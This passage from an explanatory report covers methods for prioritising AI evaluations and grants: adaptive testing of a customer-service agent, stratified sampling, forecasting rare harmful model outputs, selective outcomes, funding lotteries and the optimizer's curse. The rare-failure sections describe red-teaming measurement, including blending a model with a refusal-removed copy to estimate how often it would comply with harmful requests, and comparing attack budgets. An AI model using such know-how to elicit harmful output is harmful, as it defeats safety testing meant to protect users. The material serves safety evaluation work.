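Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this approach on an airline's customer-service agent. They used 824 recorded runs covering 70 scenarios, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They gave each scenario a fixed impact score: 5 for an irreversible action, 4 for a change that needed payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 for requests that only looked something up.

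They then replayed the records. Whenever a method chose a scenario, it received the next recorded result for that scenario, in shuffled order. They did this 30 times for each method and added up the impact of the failures found each time. The table shows the average total as a percentage of the highest possible total for the same number of runs.

| Method | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
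|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario equally often | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, most of the gain came from multiplying impact by the observed failure rate. Plain Thompson sampling did no better than a simple rule that does this, treats untried scenarios as certain to fail, and picks a scenario at random 10% of the time. The full method reached 86% by also using 17 features of each scenario that are known before any run, such as whether it involves a payment. A statistical model predicts each scenario's failure rate from these features, and the prediction counts as two extra runs. For example, an untried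 scenario with a predicted failure rate of 80% starts at Beta(2.6, 1.4), which has a mean of 65%, compared with 50% without the prediction.

By 300 runs the features no longer mattered, but both kinds of Thompson sampling were well ahead of the simple rule, which still chose 10% of its runs at random. By 700 runs, all the methods that learned from results had found nearly everything, while equal testing was still behind and would have caught up only once every record had been used. A team with a very small budget could therefore do most of this in a spreadsheet, but a team with a few hundred runs has more reason to use Thompson sampling.

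Equal testing did badly partly because it used about 34% of its 50 runs on the 24 scenarios, out of 70, that never failed in any recorded run. The full method used 2.8% of its runs on them. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few runs shouldn't count as safe, because it is merely unexamined.

These results may not carry over to dangerous failures. GPT-4o is an old model, the data cover one airline benchmark, and the failures are ordinary service mistakes. The impact scores came from a hand-written rule, so a scenario that the rule underrates would get too few runs. All 30 replays used the same 824 runs, so they show only that the order of the records didn't produce the result.

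The study's figures also imply that the agent failed often, in roughly 42% of all its runs, so a tester learns a lot from two or three tries. If the agent failed only once in 10,000 runs, all 50 runs would almost certainly pass, and Thompson sampling would have little besides the impact scores and the features to guide it.

The scoring also gives credit for finding the same failure again. The full method found about 44 failures in 50 runs, but these may have come from only a handful of scenarios, since each scenario had between 6 and 17 recorded runs. A developer probably learns much less from the tenth failed refund than from the first failed cancellation. A tester who wants variety could lower a scenario's impact each time it fails, much as a funder recalculates the value of overlapping projects after each grant.

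### Finding failures and measuring how often they happen

Forty-four failures in 50 runs is a rate of 88%, about twice the agent's actual rate, because the runs were concentrated on tests likely to produce failures. A tester who wants to estimate how often customers will encounter failures should divide the runs differently.

Suppose that 90% of an agent's requests are look-ups, which fail 2% of the time, and 10% are payments, which fail 40% of the time. The overall failure rate is 5.8%. The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave the division that measures such an overall figure most precisely. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give a version for runs that differ in cost:

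runs for group h ∝ N_h × S_h / √c_h.

N_h is the size of the group, S_h is the standard deviation of its results, and c_h is the cost of one run. For pass-or-fail results, S_h is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.14 for look-ups and 0.49 for payments. If costs are equal, each group's share of the runs is proportional to N_h × S_h. This is 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126 for look-ups and 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049 for payments, so out of 100 runs, 72 go to look-ups and 28 to payments.

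| Look-ups / payments | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 72 / 28 (Neyman) | 13 | 1.75 points |
| 90 / 10 (as in real use) | 6 | 2.04 points |
| 50 / 50 | 21 | 1.91 points |
| 5 / 95 (looking for failures) | 38 | 5.66 points |

Testing almost nothing but payments finds three times as many failures as Neyman's division, but its standard error is nearly as large as the rate it is supposed to measure. All four standard errors assume that the tester weights each group's failure rate by its share of real requests. Simply averaging the 100 results of the last division would give about 38%. (Correcting for unequal selection has its own difficulties.)

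The formula needs standard deviations that nobody knows beforehand, and a few trial runs estimate them poorly when failures are rare. With a 2% failure rate, five trial look-ups will all pass 90% of the time. Their estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula gives every remaining run to payments, which is the worst division in the table. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi in which an allocation based on a small trial was less efficient than an equal split.

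Thompson sampling can also help here. Morikawa and colleagues draw a plausible variance for each group, then run the next test in the group where another result would reduce the uncertainty most. This is the group with the highest N_h²S_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)], where N_h is the group's size, S_h² is its drawn variance and n_h is the number of tests already run in it. On a set of real online comments, this method reduced the mean squared error by about 7–14% compared with dividing the tests equally. Rules that relied on a small trial sometimes had errors more than ten times as large. An equal split is therefore a reasonable choice for a tester who knows little about the groups.

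A cheaper model can also supply the missing information. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed. They then assigned somewhat more checks to the groups with more disagreement. For the same precision, this needed 22.9% fewer expert-checked answers on average than random selection. Because they chose questions at random within each group, a misleading small model would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. They used benchmarks with known answers, so it isn't clear how many checks the method would save on open-ended safety tests.

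The best division depends on the purpose of the tests. Someone who only wants to find the best of several configurations can stop testing the weak ones early. The method in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) typically stopped after spending 1–10% of what testing everything would cost. A developer deciding whether to accept a model update may need a different division. According to *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), Neyman's division can leave too few checks on the prompts that limit the decision most.

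### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Some failures won't appear however well a tester divides the runs. If 1,000 runs all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would have about 3,000 failures a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from tests in which none occurred. Their method relies on variation in a model's answers. A model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. By estimating this probability p for each query, testers get a graded measure of risk instead of a list of passes.

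The method turns each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the riskiest queries, extreme-value theory (the statistics of unusually high or low values) suggests that

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Testers fit a and b to the ten highest scores. They can then calculate the score that only one query in n should exceed:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. With ten times as many queries, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If this trend continues, it shrinks to −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then have about a 1.7% chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with 0.01% for the riskiest of the 1,000 in testing.

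Many slightly risky queries can together matter as much as one high-risk query. If each of 100,000 queries had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because a developer relying on them could release a system too early.

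Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would write one specific harmful sentence, which developers can calculate directly from the model. Estimating the chance that it would give *any* useful instructions took at least 100 sampled answers per query. Since only the ten highest scores matter, the researchers suggest that testers could save runs by stopping early on queries unlikely to produce one.

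The forecasts can also help divide an attack budget. The researchers compared using a cheap model and a more expensive one to write attacks, for example with enough money for 50,000 queries to the cheap model or 5,000 to the other. Forecasts based on a small sample from each identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the worst probabilities found with the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives only the 79% figure.

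### When the worst kind of query is missing

The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight well beyond the data. Attackers can break the first assumption by changing tactics. The sample also has to include the kinds of query that will turn out worst. If one query in 5,000 uses an unusually effective trick, a test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none, while 100,000 real queries would contain about 20. It may be impossible to tell from the other scores that the trick exists.

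Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of the eleven models tested, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true figure was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

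These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, far fewer than the 900 in the earlier example, but a larger test doesn't reliably fix the problem. On a similar measure for one of the models, forecasts of the worst case among ten times as many prompts were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, close with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. Forecasts for some other measures, such as the length of a reply, were also too high on average. A tester therefore can't correct every forecast by multiplying it by a fixed safety factor.

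One method changes the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. During training, it repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecasts the worst deployment cases from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. Because the model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, the main version of the method uses only the adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

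In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that simply reduced the risk. In a simple navigation game, it did no better than ordinary training for reward until the researchers also corrected the forecasts statistically. On the toxic prompts, their first attempt ruined the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept a small model usable and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, reducing the total squared error by a factor of 3.2.

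This is promising, but a developer has to score a very large number of prompts during training, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. It also doesn't help an outside tester who has to judge a finished model. And a model trained to score well on a risk measure may fail in ways the measure doesn't capture, so testers would need to check it with other measures.

Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a different method, which estimates how often a model fails on a single prompt. They use a second version of the model with its tendency to refuse removed. They blend the two models' predictions for each next word in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. As the original model's share increases, compliance falls along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. They extend this line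 to estimate how often the original model would comply.

They tried this on harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, had refused 100 times out of 100. The method distinguished requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would always refuse, and it matched the accuracy of ordinary repeated testing that used up to 30 times as many runs. Pernice and Aranguri say that an earlier approach, from Angell, Singhal and colleagues' *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduces the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 20.

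The 30-fold figure is based on AUC, so it shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that its estimated failure rates are accurate. A developer would need accurate rates to predict how many failures a million users will cause. The method also needs an unsafe version of the same model. Anyone can make one from an open-weight model, but an outside tester of a closed model would have to ask the developer for one.

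## How can a prioritisation model be checked when only chosen items produce results?

A funder with money for 20 of 100 proposals will eventually learn how those 20 turned out. Most of the other 80 will produce nothing to observe, so nobody will find out whether some of them would have done better. A tester who examines only the systems at the top of a list has the same problem, known as *selective outcomes*, or "selective labels" in computer science.

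*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail decisions to explain the problem of seeing results only for chosen cases. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. Researchers can therefore check an algorithm's predictions only for released defendants, who aren't a random sample. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a model trained on past outcomes has the same gap in its training data.

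### Comparing a model with the people who chose

Suppose a panel funded 20 of 100 proposals, and the funder wants to know whether a new model would have chosen better. The model would also have picked 20, including 12 that the panel funded.

| Proposals | Number | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Panel and model both chose | 12 | 6 |
| Only the panel chose | 8 | 2 |
| Only the model chose | 8 | unknown |
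| Neither chose | 72 | unknown |

The panel's choices succeeded 40% of the time. The model chose 20 items, and six of the 12 with known results succeeded. That 50% rate doesn't show that the model is better, because nobody funded the other eight. If all eight had been funded, the model's choices would have produced between 6 and 14 successes, or 30% to 70%. The model beats the panel only if at least three of those eight would have succeeded.

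These figures do show that the model was right to reject the proposals that only the panel chose. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same asymmetry from his time advising a company that made small loans. Repayment data showed who was right when a loan officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no such data when the officer refused a loan that the model would have approved. The range of possible results for a model widens with the share of cases that it would accept and people rejected. A model can therefore be judged fairly precisely if it mostly agrees with the panel, but hardly at all if its choices are very different.

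The results of funded proposals can be a poor guide to how rejected proposals with the same score would have done, because the panel may have known something that the score left out. Suppose the panel funds 15 high-scoring proposals, of which 6 succeed, and 5 low-scoring ones, of which 3 succeed. Low scores now seem to predict success. But the panel may have funded those five only because the applicants had shown it excellent preliminary results, which the rejected low-scoring proposals lacked.

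Lakkaraju and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a method called *contraction*, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. In a grant version, a funder would assign proposals at random to two officers, one of whom funds 30 out of 100 and the other only 15. The funder would drop the 15 of the generous officer's 30 that the model ranked lowest, then compare the results of the remaining 15 with those of the strict officer's 15. All of these results are known because every project in the comparison was funded. However, the comparison can't show whether the model would find good projects that even the generous officer rejected.

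Rejected work occasionally produces results. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Many later appeared elsewhere and gathered citations. Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by average review score and selected the highest-scoring ones, up to 10% of the number accepted that year. Their citations were on average 6.6 percentile points higher than those of rejected papers picked at random (95% interval 4.1 to 8.7), so review scores still somewhat predicted citations among papers below the cut-off.

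Wang also tested a rule meant to imitate a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer push through a proposal that the others would reject. The rule favoured papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, and did about as well as picking at random. No citation record could be found for about 30% of the rejected papers, and average citations can't show whether golden tickets help reviewers find the rare breakthrough. Unlike a rejected paper, which already exists, a rejected grant proposal may never become a project.

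### Drawing a few by lot

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two conditions. First, among items with the same recorded information, whether an outcome is missing must be unrelated to what it would have been. Second, every kind of item must have had some chance of selection. A funder can meet both conditions by choosing a few items at random.

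Suppose the funder supports the 16 highest-scoring proposals and draws four more by lot from the other 84. Each of the 84 has a 4/84 chance of being drawn, so each drawn proposal stands for 21. The estimated number of successes if the funder had supported all 100 is

Σ yᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum covers the funded proposals, yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and πᵢ is the probability that the funder would choose proposal i. If 7 of the 16 succeed and 1 of the 4 does, the estimate is 7 + 21 = 28 successes. Simply averaging the 20 results would give a success rate of 40%, because high-scoring proposals are heavily overrepresented among them.

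The weighted estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose that 17 of the 84 proposals would succeed. About 40% of the time, the draw contains no successes and the estimate is zero. One success gives an estimate of 21, and two or more, which have an 18% chance, give at least 42. The standard error is about 17 successes, as large as the number the funder is trying to estimate. After ten similar rounds, with 40 proposals drawn in total, the standard error of the success rate falls from about 20 percentage points to 6.

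The lottery also reduces the expected number of successes. If the proposals ranked 17th to 20th each had a 35% chance, they would produce 1.4 successes on average, while four random draws would produce 0.8, a loss of about 0.6 successes per round, or 7% of the total. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder with a complete probability model of its proposals and reviews can always find a fixed choice with an expected value at least as high as any lottery's. The proof covers only a single round and leaves out what the funder learns for later ones.

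Drawing mostly from proposals near the cut-off reduces the loss. The funder could draw three from the next 24 and one from the last 60. If 7 of the 24 and 10 of the 60 would succeed, the loss falls to about 0.4 successes. But the single proposal from the bottom group represents all 60, which raises the standard error of the overall estimate from 17 successes to 23. This design suits a funder who wants to know whether the cut-off is in the right place, but not one who suspects that good projects are ranked far down the list.

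A funder testing a particular model can do much better by drawing from the proposals on which the model and the panel disagree. In the earlier example, the funder could draw four of the eight proposals that only the model would have chosen. Each drawn proposal then represents two, and if three of the eight would succeed, the standard error of the estimated total is about 1.5 successes. A few rounds would give the funder a good deal of evidence about the model, but none about the 72 proposals that neither the model nor the panel would have chosen.

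Small lotteries work poorly for rare dangers. In the earlier screening example, 892 AI systems passed the screen and one of them was dangerous. Checking ten of them at random would find the dangerous one only about 1% of the time. If all ten were safe, the share of dangerous systems among those that passed could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Random checks are more useful for common failures, such as a screen that misses a third of the problems it should catch.

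### What funders have learned from lotteries

Several research funders already use partial lotteries, though mostly to be fair or to save reviewers' time rather than to check reviewers' scores. Most set a minimum quality threshold and draw at random from the proposals above it. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead estimates a range for each proposal's quality, funds those clearly above the cut-off, and draws lots among those whose range includes the cut-off.

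Neither design provides evidence about proposals the funder ruled out, because they have no chance of being drawn. EMBO, a European life-sciences organisation, reports that only about 4% of applications in the Swiss pilot went into the draw. Panel members had mixed reactions, but acceptance grew and the foundation later made the method part of its normal procedure.

The Volkswagen Foundation's design is better for checking a jury. From 2017, the jury for its programme of risky projects picked the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round. The foundation then drew the same number by lot from all eligible proposals, including the jury's picks. *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, Knoke's article for the foundation, reports that 60% of projects in each group led to publications. This suggests the jury added little, but the measure is crude because it counts a minor paper the same as a breakthrough.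 The groups were also small enough that a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

The British Academy has awarded small research grants by lottery since 2022, and about 60% of applications pass its quality threshold. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 per round. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and it needs more time to assess the research.

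The new applicants also differed from the old ones. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, report an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian applicants. Comparing grants from before and after the switch would therefore mix the effect of the lottery with the effect of a different applicant pool. A funder can avoid this by comparing both methods within the same round. The Novo Nordisk Foundation planned such a trial for 2022 to 2024, in which panels would make their usual yes-or-no decision on every application and a lottery would separately choose among those in a "grey zone" (NNF, 2022).

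A lottery can also show whether winning a grant makes researchers more productive. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013, so winners and losers differ only by chance. HERC, a health economics group at Oxford, describes a study that followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers (ratio 0.95, 95% interval 0.67 to 1.39). This interval includes no effect, and the true effect may be anywhere from a one-third reduction in output to an increase of nearly 40%.

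### Success after funding and success because of funding

Most forecasters estimate whether a project will succeed if it is funded (a *conditional forecast*), whereas the New Zealand study examines whether the funding itself makes a project succeed (a *causal* question). Estimating a grant's effect by comparing the chance of success with and without it can be badly wrong when something else affects both the funder's decision and the project's success.

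Suppose a safety project has a 50% chance of getting an AI company to join as a partner. A partner makes the project more likely to succeed and also impresses the funder, who decides whether to fund it only after learning whether the company has joined.

| | Chance of funding | Success if funded | Success if not funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company joins | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Company doesn't join | 10% | 20% | 10% |

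The grant adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success whether or not the project has a partner. But most funded versions of the project have a partner and most unfunded ones don't, so the overall chance of success is 56% if the funder pays and 14% if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives these two numbers is perfectly calibrated, but a funder who subtracts them will believe that the grant adds 42 points.

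Testing can appear to increase accidents even when it prevents them, because testers mostly examine systems that already look dangerous. A good forecaster may therefore expect more accidents among tested systems than untested ones.

The funder can fix the question by asking what would happen if a coin toss decided the grant. In this example the answers are 40% and 30%, which gives the correct difference of 10 percentage points. If the funder actually decides some grants by coin toss, it can also check the forecasts, at least across many projects. Without randomisation, nobody can check forecasts like those in the FutureSearch exercise, which gave each proposal's chances at different levels of funding.

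Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) suggest building a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the example, a forecaster would estimate the grant's effect with and without the partner, then average the two estimates. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. At least one forecasting company already does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on listing the factors that matter.

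Causal forecasts are difficult to test because we can't observe what would have happened if a different decision had been made. FRI's researchers plan to use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. They can load a saved game, change one decision, and replay it many times to see what that decision caused. A game is much easier to predict than AI research, but the test could show whether AI systems that forecast well on ordinary questions do worse on conditional ones, and worse still on causal ones.

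In FRI's earlier test, AI systems did poorly on conditional questions, seemingly partly because they misunderstood what such questions mean. FRI's researchers expect the systems to improve gradually rather than suddenly. They think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but wouldn't guess how the systems compare with an average smart person.

### When forecasts decide what gets tested

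Seeing results only for funded projects also gives forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose a reviewer believes that project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has 10%. The funder will support whichever has the higher forecast, and can calculate the reviewer's Brier score only for that project. An honest reviewer gets A funded and expects a score of 0.25. A reviewer who says 5% for A gets B funded instead and expects a better (lower) score of 0.09. The funder has then chosen the worse project and has no result to check the false forecast for A against.

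A *decision market* has the same weakness. People trade on what would happen under each option, and the organiser takes the option with the best price and cancels trades on the others. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the organiser always takes the option that looks best, a trader can profit by exaggerating a worse option's chances of success.

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues later showed that this can be fixed, but only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser divides each score by the probability of choosing that option. Say that the funder supports the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest reviewer's expected score is then

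0.9 × (0.25/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09/0.1) = 0.34.

The selection probabilities cancel, so the reviewer can't improve their expected score by influencing which item is chosen. If the reviewer reports 5% for A, the expected score now rises to about 0.54, which is worse. The weights are the same as in the funding lottery, where a proposal with a 4/84 chance of selection counts 21 times.

The funder must carry out the less promising choice when it is drawn, and a forecaster's score can depend heavily on a few unlikely draws. The method also removes only the incentive created by scoring, so a reviewer may still want a particular project funded.

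### Testing on old cases

Waiting for new results is slow, so developers often test a model on past cases, which is called *backtesting*. A model can rank the proposals from 2022 today, while a programme officer who knows how they turned out can't judge them afresh. Backtesting removes the problem of selective outcomes only if somebody has recorded results for every candidate. The replayed experiments used to test research world models had such records, but grant archives rarely do.

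The safest way to split the data is by date. If a developer trains the model on grants up to 2022 and tests it on those from 2023, it has only the kind of information it would have had at the time. With a random split, the model could learn from 2024 data how a field developed and then be tested on grants made in 2021. A random split could also separate two grants to the same team, putting one in the training set and the other in the test set.

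Even with a split by date, information about the outcomes can still reach the model, which is called *leakage*. A language model's training data may include a project's results. If the model has memorised the outcomes of 20% of the test cases and is right on 60% of the rest, it will score 68%, but it will lose the extra eight points on new proposals. Testing only on outcomes later than the training data helps, but if the model can search the web, the developer also has to block later pages and later edits to old ones.

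The old records may contain information that was added later. Wang notes that the conference review scores may include changes reviewers made during discussion, so a model that uses them would have more information than one sorting new submissions. A grant database might replace the original budget with the final one, which could reveal that the funder extended the project.

Finally, a rule that worked on old cases can stop working when the field changes, a problem known as *drift*. Wang also ranked rejected papers by how much the reviewers disagreed. Over the years to 2023 (leaving out 2020, when the scoring scale was different), this beat random selection by 3.8 percentile points, and the 95% interval excluded zero. In 2024, the first year a funder could have used the rule after seeing those results, it did 3.1 points worse than random. That could be chance, or partly due to incomplete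 citation records.

Drift is probably worse in AI safety, where a method for testing one generation of models may not work on the next. Repeating the backtest with several end dates helps show whether the results hold up. The most convincing check is still to record the model's ranking before anyone makes a decision, let people choose as usual, and add a small lottery.

### Outcomes decades away

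None of these checks works if the outcome that matters won't be known until 2070. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose two substitutes.

One approach is to forecast nearer events linked to the distant outcome. Karger and colleagues give the example of AI causing major upheaval in white-collar jobs by 2040, for which experts in 2015 had picked three early signs. The signs in a good set correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with each other, so each adds new information. Forecasts of the signs can be scored in the ordinary way within a few years. The link to the long-run outcome is still a matter of judgement, because nobody has yet seen which signs come before it.

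In *reciprocal scoring*, the organisers randomly divide forecasters with excellent track records into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If one team's median forecast is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and the other team predicted 3%, the organisers can score that prediction the next day. This also works for questions that may never have an objective answer, such as which of several policies would reduce the risk most.

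The method assumes that a careful forecaster will expect the other team to be careful too, so the best way to predict the other team's answer is to work out the most likely truth. But forecasters could also score well by agreeing on an answer in advance, or by all giving an obvious round number without thinking, so the rules have to make both impractical or unattractive. Karger and colleagues say that scores from this method are highly correlated with ordinary accuracy, at least on short-run questions.

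Reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that both teams share. For example, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought all four AI results unlikely. Two teams of such forecasters would probably have predicted each other's answers quite well and earned good scores while being badly wrong. Mixing people who disagree about AI into both teams would change the median but wouldn't show who is right.

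Karger and colleagues accept that these scores are imperfect substitutes, and would trust them only where they make forecasts less noisy or less biased, or help to predict things that can be checked. A funder could test this by asking the same teams about long-run risks, such as those in 2070, and about AI results due within a year. If the teams that predict each other best do no better than the others on the one-year questions, the funder has little reason to rely on their long-run answers.

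## What goes wrong when a measurable stand-in becomes the target?

Funders and testers can rarely measure what they care about, such as how much harm a project will prevent, so they rank items by a proxy. People sometimes game proxies, but a ranking can mislead even when everyone is honest and every estimate is unbiased.

### Why the top project disappoints

Suppose a funder estimates the value of 20 projects. The true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around an average that the funder sets to 0. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error, which also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

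Suppose the true values of 20 projects are drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent error drawn from the same curve. The variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64. Half of the variance in the estimates is error, so on average half of that 2.64 is also error, and the project's true value averages only 1.32.

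*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best project, and its true value is no higher than the best project's. So the chosen project's overestimate is at least as large as the best project's, which averages zero because the best project's estimate is unbiased.

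The disappointment grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, it averages 85% of the error's standard deviation with three options and 154% with ten. It is smaller when the options differ in quality, but the reduction is less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation, and the correction raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart.

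Picking the project with the highest estimate is still much better than picking at random, which would average 0. Always picking the best project would average 1.87. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two gaps. In this example, the top estimate exceeds the chosen project's true value by 1.32 on average, and the best project's true value by 0.77. The difference, 0.55, is the regret from choosing the wrong project. Correcting the top estimate downward doesn't reduce that regret, because the funder still has the same project.

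When estimates are noisier, the option with the highest estimate tends to have a higher estimate but a lower true value. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the top estimate would average 4.17, and the true value of that option would average 0.83.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the funder would have expected beforehand. For bell curves the formula is

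corrected estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

Here m is the average true value in the project's group, τ is the standard deviation of true values in that group, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. In the example the fraction is 1/2, so 2.64 becomes 1.32.

Shrinkage can change the order of projects only if they differ in m, τ or σ. Even when the order stays the same, shrinkage can change the decision, because a funder who can reliably get 1.5 from another use of the money should choose that instead. In the table below, τ is 1 throughout.

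| Project | Estimate | Group average | Standard deviation of error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick forecast | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C: quick forecast, stronger group | 1.8 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| B: careful pilot study | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Project A drops from first to last, since its high estimate comes from a noisy method and an unremarkable group.

Ben-Haim objects that the funder does not know these distributions. The funder can estimate the fraction in the formula by having two reviewers judge the same projects separately. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their estimates equals that fraction. If the reviewers share a mistaken view of the field, the correlation will be too high and the funder will not shrink the estimates enough.

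The same correction applies to AI forecasts of grant outcomes. FutureSearch forecast 18 gains, which average about 14 percentage points. If half of the variance in those gains were error, ControlAI's gain would shrink from 31 points to about 23, and the two smallest gains would rise from 3 to about 9.

There is good evidence that shrinkage improves estimates, though it comes from online experiments rather than safety grants. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The original results differed from the repeats by 1.280 thousandths on average. Shrinking the original results by one common rule reduced this error to 1.121, and a more flexible method reduced it to 1.012, 21% below the uncorrected error. The repeats also contain noise that no method could predict, so the improvement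 in estimating the true effects is probably larger. Mudd and colleagues work at Meta and were testing their own method. They measured the accuracy of the estimates rather than whether Meta made better decisions.

The flexible method shrinks extreme estimates less than the common rule does. With the average set to zero, it replaces τ² in the formula with (estimate² + τ²)/4. If τ and σ are both 1, an estimate of 2.64 becomes 1.76 rather than 1.32, and an estimate of 10 becomes 9.6 rather than 5. This helps when a few items really are exceptional. In simulations with many extreme true effects, the common rule did worse than no correction. AI safety grants may also vary this widely in value, since many of the researchers who valued Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants attributed most of the total value to a single grant.

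However, an estimate of 10 could also be an exceptional mistake, which the flexible method would barely adjust. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that choosing higher scores still leads to better items when errors follow a bell curve. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the correlation between score and true value becomes negative among the top scores.

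Suppose that one forecast in 100 contains an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, big enough to put any project first. A list of 20 projects has an 18% chance of containing at least one such error, but a list of 500 has a chance of over 99%. Cheap AI forecasts make it easy to rank 500 proposals, so somebody should read the reasoning behind the top few before acting on them.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

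A measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. This is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which call for different remedies.

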